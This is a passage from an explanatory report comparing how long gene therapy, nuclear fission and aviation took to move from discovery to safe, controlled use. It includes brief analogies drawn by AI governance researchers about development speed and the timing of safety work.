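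Scientists around the world condemned the work, and some called for a moratorium on editing embryos for pregnancy. He Jiankui went to prison for three years, and China tightened its rules. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) describes him as still the only researcher known to have engineered embryos for implantation. The punishment may have deterred others, although anyone who did the same would have good reason to hide it.

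Unlike Gelsinger's death, the scandal did not stop work on treating patients. Within months, doctors gave CRISPR-edited cells to the first volunteers in the trials of Casgevy, which became the first approved CRISPR treatment when British regulators cleared it in November 2023. The FDA approved it that December.

Casgevy treats sickle-cell disease, in which faulty hemoglobin bends red blood cells out of shape so that they block small vessels and cause severe pain. It leaves the mutation in place but restarts production of fetal hemoglobin, which a genetic switch shuts down after birth. Doctors take stem cells from the patient's blood, disable that switch with CRISPR, destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. In the trial behind the American approval, 29 of the 31 patients with long enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

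That is a very good result for a disease that had repeatedly put these patients in hospital. It is weaker evidence about rare harms, because the trial had treated only 44 people by then, and a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred would have a 64 percent chance of appearing in none of them. Casgevy also succeeded partly by avoiding the hardest problem, delivery inside the body, but that approach requires chemotherapy that can leave patients infertile.

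### Base editing and a treatment for one infant

Base editors change one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Researchers make them by attaching a Cas9 that can no longer make a full cut to an enzyme that chemically converts one base into another. One common type turns A into a base that the cell reads as G. Base editing avoids most of the lost letters and rearranged chromosomes that a full cut can cause, though the editor may still alter other letters nearby.

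In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used a base editor to treat KJ Muldoon, an infant with CPS1 deficiency. Babies with this disease can't clear ammonia from their blood, and about half die in early infancy. KJ's CPS1 gene had a T where there should have been a C. On the opposite strand that error appears as an A in place of a G, which a base editor can fix. The team packed the instructions for the editor into tiny droplets of fat, which the liver readily takes up from the blood, so the treatment needed no virus.

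The team designed and manufactured the treatment within six months of KJ's birth, according to *CRISPR Technology*. In that time they also found that it edited 42 percent of liver cells in mice, checked its safety in monkeys and obtained the FDA's permission to treat one patient. KJ received a low first dose at about seven months of age and one three times as large about a month later. In the seven weeks after the first dose he could eat more protein, and doctors halved the medicine that removes ammonia from his blood. He also recovered from viral infections that might otherwise have caused a dangerous rise in ammonia. Tests showed temporary signs of stress in the liver but no serious side effects (*Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*). A researcher quoted in BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* in April 2026 described him as thriving.

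Six months is very fast, but the work built on earlier research. According to Penn Medicine, the two doctors who led it had been studying customized editing since 2023. They could also draw on much older research into the disease and the fat droplets. KJ is only one patient, and he still needed medicine. His case shows that a team can build such a treatment in time to help a sick baby, but how often it would work in other children is still unknown.

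### Deaths and tumors since 2025

*A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026) describes the second personalized base-editing case, a six-year-old in Shanghai whom news reports call Mei. She had a single wrong letter in a gene that affects brain development. She spoke in simple sentences and was falling behind in kindergarten, but her condition did not threaten her life. In March 2025, a month after KJ's first dose, doctors infused trillions of viruses carrying a base editor into her spinal fluid. She died seven days later of a severe immune reaction. The researchers published their animal work in *Nature* in early 2026 without mentioning her, and the public did not learn of her death until that July.

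The trial clearly resembled the one in 1999. All four monkeys given the therapy had moderate or severe liver damage, and the hospital's ethics committee approved the trial before reviewing the final safety report, according to Telecinco's *Una niña de seis años muere tras una terapia experimental* (2026). Mei's parents said nobody had warned them she could die. Researchers had known since Gelsinger's death to take warning signs in monkeys seriously and to think carefully before testing a risky treatment on someone with a mild disease. But Chinese rules let hospitals run some early trials without the national drug regulator's approval, so no outside authority had to check that this team had applied those lessons.

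The hospital was fined about $3,600, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene-editing trial draws fire* (2026). In June 2026, the month before the story broke, China had restricted cutting-edge trials to certain hospitals and barred institutions from charging patients for research. *Nature* and the university have since opened investigations.

A boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, died in another Chinese editing trial in August 2025. He was the fourth and last participant and had received a high dose of AAV. The developer, HuidaGene, attributed his death to lung failure during a severe immune reaction. It disclosed the death a year later, after a long investigation by journalists (Bloomberg's *Child died in Chinese biotech firm’s gene editing trial*). Approved products have caused deaths too. In 2025 two teenagers with Duchenne died of liver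 failure after receiving Elevidys, a gene therapy already sold in the United States.

Cancer has also become a concern again, this time with AAV, a vector whose DNA was supposed to stay out of the chromosomes. In January 2026 the FDA stopped two REGENXBIO trials after a routine scan found a brain tumor in a five-year-old treated four years earlier. The tumor cells had vector DNA inserted into a chromosome and an overactive gene that can promote cancer. REGENXBIO (2026) said that nobody had established the cause, and that none of the 32 patients in the second trial, which tested a related therapy for Hunter syndrome, was known to have a tumor. By August, investigators had found masses on the spines of five patients who had received the Hunter therapy, and the FDA halted testing of it again (Alvarado (2026), in *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*).

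In November 2026 Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma, its AAV therapy for spinal muscular atrophy (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). These reports alone do not show that the therapy caused the tumors. To judge that, investigators also need to know how many children have had the treatment, how many tumors to expect among those children without it, and whether the tumor cells contain inserted vector DNA.

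Most of these harms seem to come from getting the treatment into the body, and the accounts of the two Chinese deaths do not mention stray edits. A gene-editing researcher told Caixin Global (2026) that the difficult part of Mei's treatment was delivery, not correcting the gene. CRISPR has made it much easier to change a gene, but it has done far less to solve the delivery problem that limited the OTC trial in the 1990s.

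In the same period, a CRISPR drug worked against a rare swelling disorder in a late-stage trial, and the FDA approved a gene therapy that treats hearing loss, according to BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*.

### Approving a treatment for one patient

An ordinary drug trial compares groups of patients, which is impossible when a mutation affects only one known child. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on its "plausible mechanism framework". A developer must identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the therapy acts on it and confirm that the edit happened. Records of how untreated patients usually fare can replace a control group. For full approval, patients' health, or a laboratory measure known to predict it, must also improve. The FDA would keep collecting safety data after approval and could withdraw a treatment if the results were disappointing.

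Some developers thought this too cautious. EveryONE Medicines, which made personalized therapies, announced its closure in March 2026. A source blamed the closure on having to file a separate application for each drug. British regulators were running a pilot scheme that approved the process for making such drugs, so a company could reuse much of its paperwork.

On October 27, the FDA proposed letting one application cover a family of editors for different mutations in the same gene. Later versions could rely mainly on laboratory evidence if they stayed within limits set in advance. Peter Marks, then the FDA's head of biological drugs, had argued for something similar in 2024, joking that the agency couldn't handle "three billion visits" a year, one for each letter of the genome (BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*). These documents are still drafts, and the officials who wrote the February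 framework have left the agency.

The framework makes sense for a baby who will probably die before anyone could organize a conventional trial. But a sound mechanism is little help in predicting how a patient will react to the carrier. Mei's doctors also knew the exact mutation and had an editor aimed at it. Small trials followed by monitoring will also miss some harms. The SCID-X1 leukemias, for example, did not appear for at least two years. Fast approval therefore seems easier to defend for treatments like KJ's, which reuse a carrier already tested in many people, than for a first attempt in a new organ.

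### Where the seventy years went

Four well-documented events divide the seventy years into periods, each with a different main obstacle.

| Period | Years | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Double helix to copied genes in bacteria, 1953–1973 | 20 | Biologists could not yet read, cut or join genes |
| Copied genes to the first approved trial, 1973–1990 | 17 | They had no good way to get a gene into enough human cells |
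| First approved trial to first European approval, 1990–2012 | 22 | Dangers that appeared only in patients, redesign of vectors, lost confidence |
| CRISPR demonstration to approved treatment, 2012–2023 | 11 | Turning the tool into a treatment and testing it |

The first 37 years, more than half of the total, passed before the FDA approved the first trial of a therapeutic gene. Missing knowledge and tools account for nearly all of that time. More money might have shortened it, but for much of the period nobody was working on gene therapy because the necessary techniques did not exist.

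Loss of confidence mattered most in the third period. If Gelsinger's death delayed the field by a full decade, that is one-seventh of the total time. But the delay may have had little effect on the final date, because CRISPR came out of research on how bacteria fight viruses, and more active gene-therapy trials would not obviously have brought it sooner. The delay most hurt patients whom added genes could have helped, who might otherwise have had treatments well before 2012.

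Waiting for results took only about four of CRISPR's eleven years, from the first patients in the Casgevy trials to approval. But better laboratory tools do least to shorten this wait. A leukemia that appears five years after treatment can't be found sooner unless researchers discover an early sign of it. Regulators can approve a treatment sooner only by accepting more uncertainty about its later effects, as they did with Casgevy.

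The eleven-year and seventy-year figures are both correct, but either can mislead. CRISPR moved quickly because its developers inherited decades of work. Doctors already knew how to collect, alter and return blood stem cells, and biologists already knew that fetal hemoglobin eases sickle-cell disease. People working in a field without that groundwork should not expect to finish in eleven years. The seventy-year figure overstates how long people spent trying, because it includes two decades when nobody could move a single gene.

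### The four dates

The dates below are for treatments that change a patient's genes, either by adding genes or by editing existing ones. The lenient definition of controlled use requires only one approved editing treatment, while the strict definition requires routine correction of most inherited diseases.

| Measure | Lenient definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1953 | 1953 |
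| Demonstration | 1990 | 1990 |
| First use | 1990 | 1990 |
| Controlled use | 2023 | Not reached by late 2026 |
| Time to controlled use | 70 years | At least 73 years |
| Gap between use and control | 33 years | At least 36 years |

Demonstration and first use fall in the same year because the first trial in which a transferred gene worked was also an attempt to treat sick children. This report dates the first use of bacterial insulin to its approval, but approval would be a poor marker for gene therapy because trial patients suffered many of the worst harms. Starting from the European approval in 2012 instead would shorten the lenient gap to 11 years.

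Even the lenient date covers only editing outside the body, because regulators approved Casgevy for cells that doctors edit there. Sixteen months after the British approval, Mei died after an attempt to edit cells inside the brain.

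## Nuclear fission, from discovery to weapons and power reactors

Physicists took less than seven years to get from the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, to a working bomb, whereas biologists took 37 years to get from the double helix to the first approved trial of a therapeutic gene. Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovered fission in December 1938. A team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in 1942, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and a Soviet reactor began supplying an electricity grid in 1954. Safety measures came much more slowly. American weapons got some of their most important protections against accidents only in the late 1970s, and regulators were still changing reactor rules after the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

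### Seven years to a bomb, sixteen to the grid

Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934, but thought they were making new, heavier elements. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the correct explanation as simple and obvious in retrospect, but the world's physicists and chemists missed it for four years.

A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction keeps itself going. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. Within about a week of the news of fission spreading in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw that it might make a chain reaction possible.

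Getting the material took far longer. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily, and it is chemically identical to the rest. Separating it took about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. The alternative was plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor and which chemists can separate much more cheaply.

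Plutonium was harder than uranium to turn into a bomb. A uranium bomb could work like a gun, firing one piece of metal into another. In 1944 Emilio Segrè found that reactor-made plutonium contained a form that splits spontaneously and gives off stray neutrons, which would start the reaction before the pieces had come together properly. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) explains that this finding ruled out the gun design for plutonium. Researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory therefore turned to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

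The seven years include a slow start. Lyman Briggs, who ran the first American uranium committee, filed away a British report that a bomb was practical without showing it to the committee's scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Ord puts American spending at $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. All five major powers in the war tried to build a bomb, but only the United States, with British help, finished before the war ended. Seven years is therefore the fastest team's time rather than an average. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

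Reactors came before bombs but took more than a decade to supply electricity to the public. Fermi's group built the first reactor from graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago stadium and started it on December 2, 1942. The next reactors made plutonium for weapons. In June 1954, a small plant at Obninsk, near Moscow, began supplying electricity to the grid.

### Why a reactor can be controlled

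The behavior of a chain reaction depends on its multiplication factor, usually written k:

k = neutrons in one generation ÷ neutrons in the generation before

The reaction dies out if k is below 1, stays steady if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1. In a bomb, k is close to 2, and each generation of fissions lasts about ten billionths of a second. Eighty doublings, enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium, take less than a millionth of a second.

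In a reactor, a material called a moderator slows the neutrons down, and k stays very near 1. Even so, the reaction looks too fast to control. In a typical water-cooled reactor a generation lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second. If k rose to just 1.001, there would be 10,000 generations in the next second, and the power would multiply by

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

No mechanical rod can move into place quickly enough to stop that. Reactors are controllable because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons arrive late. They come from the radioactive fragments of split nuclei, which release them after delays that range from a fraction of a second to over a minute and average about 13 seconds. This small share dominates the average time between generations:

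0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

There are now about 12 generations per second instead of 10,000. With k at 1.001, power grows by about 1.2 percent a second and doubles in about a minute. A more exact calculation, which treats the shorter and longer delays separately, gives a doubling time of about 40 seconds. That leaves plenty of time to slide in control rods, which absorb neutrons and bring k back down.

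The protection disappears when k reaches about 1.0065. The neutrons that appear immediately can then sustain the reaction without the late ones, a condition called prompt criticality. With k at 1.01, power would double about every fiftieth of a second. Three operators at a small army reactor in Idaho died in January 1961 after one of them pulled the central control rod out too far by hand and made the reactor prompt critical.

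Fermi's group stayed well below the limit, with a k of about 1.0006. The reactor's power doubled roughly every two minutes until Fermi had it shut down at half a watt. Physicists had discovered delayed neutrons in early 1939, so they understood before they built a reactor why it would be controllable. But the margin came from a property of uranium, and a later designer could still build a reactor that exceeded the limit.

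### How the Chernobyl design lost its margin

The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl used graphite as its moderator and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer, so the chain reaction sped up and produced more heat and more steam. In most Western reactors the water is also the moderator, so losing it slows the reaction.

On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The reactor's power had dropped far too low, and they had pulled out nearly all the control rods to keep it running. Most of the rods therefore had far to travel, and inserting them fully took almost 20 seconds. If all the cooling water had turned to steam, k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, would have risen by several times the 0.65 percent that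 separates a controllable reactor from a runaway one.

The rods had a flaw. Their lower sections were graphite, which pushed water out of the bottom of the core as the rods began to descend and raised k there for the first few seconds. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods added to the reaction they were supposed to stop. Within seconds the reactor passed prompt criticality, and explosions destroyed it.

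Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the graphite at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but nobody had fixed it or properly warned the Chernobyl operators. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimate of 4,000 eventual cancer deaths. That figure has to come from a model, because doctors can't distinguish these cancers from the far larger number that would have occurred anyway.

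### Three accidents with three different causes

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began after the chain reaction had stopped. The fragments of split nuclei keep producing heat, about 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown, so the core still needs cooling. A valve stuck open and let the cooling water drain away. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but the warning never reached the crew in Pennsylvania. After the accident, American power companies set up an organization to share such reports, trained operators on realistic simulators and redesigned their control rooms.

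After Chernobyl, engineers gave the remaining reactors of that type faster control rods, permanent neutron absorbers and more highly enriched fuel. These changes would not have helped at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011. The control rods there worked when an earthquake struck, but a tsunami roughly 14 meters high flooded most of the backup generators, and three cores melted. Regulators then required plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator.

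Making reactors safe has taken so long partly because severe accidents are rare. Engineers may not discover a weakness for decades, and fixing it may do nothing about other weaknesses.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb existed, physicists investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a group at Berkeley to consider a larger weapon, in which a fission explosion would set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. If it made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, the energy they released might make others fuse, and the reaction could spread around the world.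 Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

To find out, the physicists compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy, mainly as radiation from electrons. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes. If the losses are larger than the gains at every temperature, the fusion reaction dies out.

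Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists made pessimistic assumptions. In the version Los Alamos wrote up in 1946, they assumed that every direct collision between two nuclei produces a reaction and that all the energy released heats the air. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the energy gained from fusion at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures roughly a thousand times those inside a fission bomb.

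The first nuclear bomb test, Trinity, took place on July 16, 1945. Bethe said in a 1991 interview, cited in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that physicists already knew before the test that it could not ignite the atmosphere. Fermi jokingly took bets at the time on whether the test would destroy the world.

Ord praises the physicists for checking but doubts that they checked well enough. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, so a calculation that everyone's life depended on got less scrutiny than an ordinary journal article. The physicists also badly wanted the bomb to work. Ord compares the episode with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen-bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT and got three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing.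 Ord would have wanted a separate team to repeat the ignition calculation and another to make the strongest case against proceeding.

The comparison with Castle Bravo is a little unfair to the 1942 group. The Bravo designers used their best guess, whereas the ignition calculation deliberately exaggerated the danger, so one wrong number was less likely to reverse the answer. But exaggerating a known reaction does not protect against an unknown one, and the 1946 report left open the possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. A fuller calculation in 1979 ruled that out. It found that even the oceans would ignite only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do, and if someone set off a bomb equal to 20 trillion tons of TNT.

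The American calculation could have protected the world only if other countries had done the same work. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a definite answer about whether a chain reaction might run out of control.

### Safeguards that came after the weapons

Most protections against accidental explosions and unauthorized use came years after the weapons themselves. At first, crews kept a bomb's nuclear core separate and inserted it only when they might need it. In the late 1950s the United States switched to sealed bombs with the core already inside, and bombers carried many of them on alert. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs completed most of its arming steps as it fell. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

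| Safeguard | In American weapons | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | From the late 1950s | If a crash or fire sets off the ordinary explosive at one point, almost no nuclear explosion follows |
| Permissive action links | Ordered in 1962 | The weapon cannot be armed without a code |
| Strong links and weak links | From 1977 | One part blocks the arming signal unless it receives a unique pattern, and another fails early in a fire and disables the weapon |
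| Insensitive high explosive | From the late 1970s | Fire or impact is very unlikely to set off the ordinary explosive |

President Kennedy ordered code locks on nuclear weapons in June 1962, seventeen years after Hiroshima. The first locks were for weapons in Europe, where allied troops could physically reach American bombs. Missile submarines did not get comparable locks until the 1990s. In 1968 the Pentagon required that, for new weapons, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. The main way of meeting this requirement was a set of safety devices called strong links and weak links, which entered service in 1977.

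Part of the delay in adopting locks came from a conflict between two military requirements. A weapon had to work whenever the president ordered its use and never otherwise. Commanders feared that a lock might fail in wartime, so for years the armed forces were reluctant to accept locks. By contrast, checking whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere required only a few physicists and did not make the bomb any less useful.

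### How abrupt the jump in explosive power was

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, pound for pound. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). Grace's research project, AI Impacts, measured how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* (Davey, 2017) reports that explosive power per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years and then doubled more than eleven times at once. At the earlier pace of at least 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings would have taken at least 6,000 years.

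In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts later revised its estimate of the jump to about 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000. Nuclear weapons were the only technology Grace had found by 2017 with a jump of substantially more than a century. Most of the other technologies showed a jump of 10 to 30 years, or none.

Early nuclear weapons do not appear to have made explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development. These figures are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

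The jump in explosive power happened because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and no source of energy lies in between. Grace rejects the explanation that it came from critical mass, the amount of material below which a chain reaction cannot sustain itself. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger from 1938 to 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of ordinary progress. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of such a jump may also explain why the money arrived all at once, since there was little point in spending small sums on something that only a huge effort could produce.

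Some writers cite nuclear weapons when arguing that AI could improve suddenly. Grace points out that their analogy concerns a single pile of uranium, which does almost nothing until it reaches critical mass and then reacts very fast. An AI able to improve itself might cross a similar threshold. This differs from the claim that AI technology will leap ahead as explosives did in 1945. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

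### What AI researchers take from this history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several focus on the years between 1938 and 1945, when scientists could see a dangerous technology coming but did not yet have it. These works disagree about secrecy. Szilard persuaded some physicists to withhold their findings, including Fermi's on the properties of graphite, but could not stop Joliot-Curie's team in Paris from publishing. In Hatz's summary, Grace judges Szilard's efforts a limited or ambiguous success, while Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damages the trust rivals need to cooperate.

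Ord argues that AI developers have to do safety research alongside the rest of their work. Some people have suggested building more powerful systems first and working on control just before they reach general intelligence, but that plan requires a lead over competitors long enough to do the work. Soviet spies had a summary of the key British report by September 1941, about when American scientists saw it, and a detailed description of the implosion bomb by October 1945. From such cases, Ord estimates that key ideas would leak within two months to two years even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rivals would then be so close behind that the leading developer would have almost no time to work on control.

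Ord's conclusion is sensible, but the Soviet case only partly supports it. Even with excellent spying, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans, because it also needed uranium, reactors and factories. Four years would be a useful head start for safety work, but the United States used little of it that way and ordered its first code locks only in 1962. AI developers might have less time before a rival catches up. Hatz notes that some researchers compare advanced computer chips to uranium, because both are physical and governments can control them. But a trained AI model is a file, and a thief who copied it would not have to repeat the training.

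In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance and rejected it. A treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons came only in 1968. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up, according to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*.

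Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) say in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that Chernobyl taught engineers that safety devices cannot make up for an inherently unsafe reactor. They see the same mistake in AI, where developers usually give a model most of its abilities first and then train it to behave. They propose rewriting the training text so that a model learns values together with knowledge from the beginning. They offer this as an idea to consider and have not tested it.

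Chernobyl supports Aydin and colleagues' warning about relying on safety devices, because the reactor's emergency rods made the accident worse. But engineers improved the other reactors of that type without replacing them, and several are still running. A design that is safe against one failure may also not be safe against another. The chain reaction in the Fukushima reactors naturally slows when the water boils away, but they still melted down because they had no electricity to run their pumps. The industry has moved in the direction they describe, but slowly. Reactors that can cool themselves for about three days without power or operators did not enter commercial service until 2018, more than thirty years after Chernobyl.

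### The four dates

For weapons, the lenient definition of controlled use covers only accidents, and its end date is the arrival of the first weapons with strong links and weak links. The strict definition also requires control over deliberate use. For power reactors, the lenient definition uses a limit that American regulators adopted in 1986: reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbor's existing risk of accidental death. In 1990 the regulators published risk estimates for five plants, and all five met the limit. The strict definition requires every reactor in the world to meet a common international target of at most one severely damaged core in 10,000 years of operation.

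| Measure | Weapons, lenient | Weapons, strict | Reactors, lenient | Reactors, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1938 | 1938 | 1938 | 1938 |
| Demonstration | 1945 | 1945 | 1942 | 1942 |
| First use | 1945 | 1945 | 1954 | 1954 |
| Controlled use | 1977 | Not reached by late 2026 | 1990 | Not reached by late 2026 |
| Time to controlled use | 39 years | At least 88 years | 52 years | At least 88 years |
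| Gap between use and control | 32 years | At least 81 years | 36 years | At least 72 years |

The 1977 date errs on the early side, because older American bombs without the new mechanisms stayed in service for years afterwards and other countries disclose little about their own bombs. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments still threaten to, and no one has agreed on how much harm from their use would be acceptable.

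Counting the reactors that made plutonium for the first bombs would move first use back to 1944 and lengthen both gaps for reactors by ten years. The 1990 estimates mostly covered failures that begin inside a plant, not disasters like the tsunami at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the three accidents destroyed or badly damaged five cores, about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is two and a half times the target rate.

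## Aircraft and jet engines, and the argument that safety comes by refinement

Aircraft engineers have had hundreds of crashes to learn from, compared with three severe accidents at nuclear power reactors. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents since 1959, in which 30,434 people on board died. Over the same period, the rate of fatal accidents per flight fell more than a hundredfold. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, expects AI to become safe in the same way, as engineers build, test and correct it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, points out that making aircraft safe took many decades.

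### From the Wright brothers to today's accident rates

In 1809 George Cayley, an English landowner, published the principle of the airplane, in which a fixed wing holds the machine up while an engine pushes it forward. For most of the next century nobody had a light enough engine or a good way to steer. On December 17, 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. A passenger died in one of their airplanes in 1908. By 1911 airplanes were carrying mail, and the Italian army was using them to scout in Libya. The first scheduled passenger airline opened in Florida in 1914.

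Boeing's statistics on jet accidents begin in 1959, when jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures (Werfelman, *80 Years of Aviation Safety*). Few jets were flying then, so a handful of crashes had a large effect on the rate. By 1969 the rate was below five. The figures for recent years from IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, and the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also include propeller-driven airliners.

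| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | More than 35 | Boeing |
| 1969 | Fewer than 5 | Boeing |
| 2012–2016 | 0.29 | IATA |
| 2021–2025 | 0.18 | IATA |
| 2025 | 0.11 | ICAO |

Recent counts of fatal accidents vary widely between organizations. For 2025, Boeing lists three, ICAO four and IATA eight. Boeing leaves out the deadliest, the Air India crash that killed 260 people in June, because investigators have not settled its cause. By ICAO's count, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. Averages over several years are therefore more informative than a single year's figure.

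Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) links the decline to four generations of jets. The first generation, with dials and simple autopilots, had 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights in its last ten-year average, and the second had 1.11. The third generation added electronic displays and warnings of high ground ahead, and its latest rate is 0.14. The fourth, whose computers block commands that would make the pilot lose control, has a latest rate of 0.04.

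Airbus has an interest in this comparison because its aircraft make 79 percent of fourth-generation flights. The early jets also flew when pilot training and air traffic control were worse. That can't explain the gap between the two newest generations, which operate at the same time, but differences between the airlines that fly them may explain some of it.

### The jet engine

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backward, past a turbine that drives the compressor. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on one in January 1930 and first ran an engine in April 1937. Hans von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight, in Germany in August 1939. British and German jets were in military service by the summer of 1944, although the German engines often lasted 25 hours or less. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, first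 flew in July 1949 and began carrying passengers in May 1952.

Regulators took another three decades to trust two jet engines over an ocean. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began allowing 120 minutes for aircraft with sufficiently reliable engines. The benchmark was about one shutdown in flight per 20,000 hours of engine running. On a seven-hour crossing, the chance that one engine stops and the other also stops within the next two hours is then about

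(2 × 7 ÷ 20,000) × (2 ÷ 20,000) = 0.00000007

or one in 14 million. The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, which isn't always true. In 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of an airliner over New York, although everyone survived the landing on the Hudson River.

### Why the Comets broke up

Cracks in the cabin, not engine failures, caused the Comet's most famous crashes. The Comet flew higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin pressure had to be kept 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside. The cabin stretched slightly on every flight and relaxed on landing. Repeated stretching can make cracks grow in metal at loads far too small to break it at once, a process called metal fatigue. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* traces published work on fatigue back to 1837, but in the 1940s engineers still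 had no good way to predict it in a pressurized cabin.

On January 10, 1954, a Comet climbing out of Rome broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, airlines stopped flying Comets while de Havilland modified every part its engineers thought might have caused the crash, including the wings, controls and engines. They did not suspect metal fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on March 23, and 16 days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The British authorities then withdrew the aircraft's permission to fly. A Comet had also broken up near Calcutta in 1953, killing 43, but that crash is still officially attributed to a thunderstorm.

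The Naples wreck lay too deep to recover much of it, so investigators concentrated on Elba, where searchers had raised 70 percent of the aircraft by the end of August. Meanwhile, government researchers put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. Water barely compresses, so the cabin would split without exploding, and they could repair it and continue. The fuselage had already made 1,230 real flights, and after 1,830 simulated ones it tore open at the corner of an escape-hatch window.

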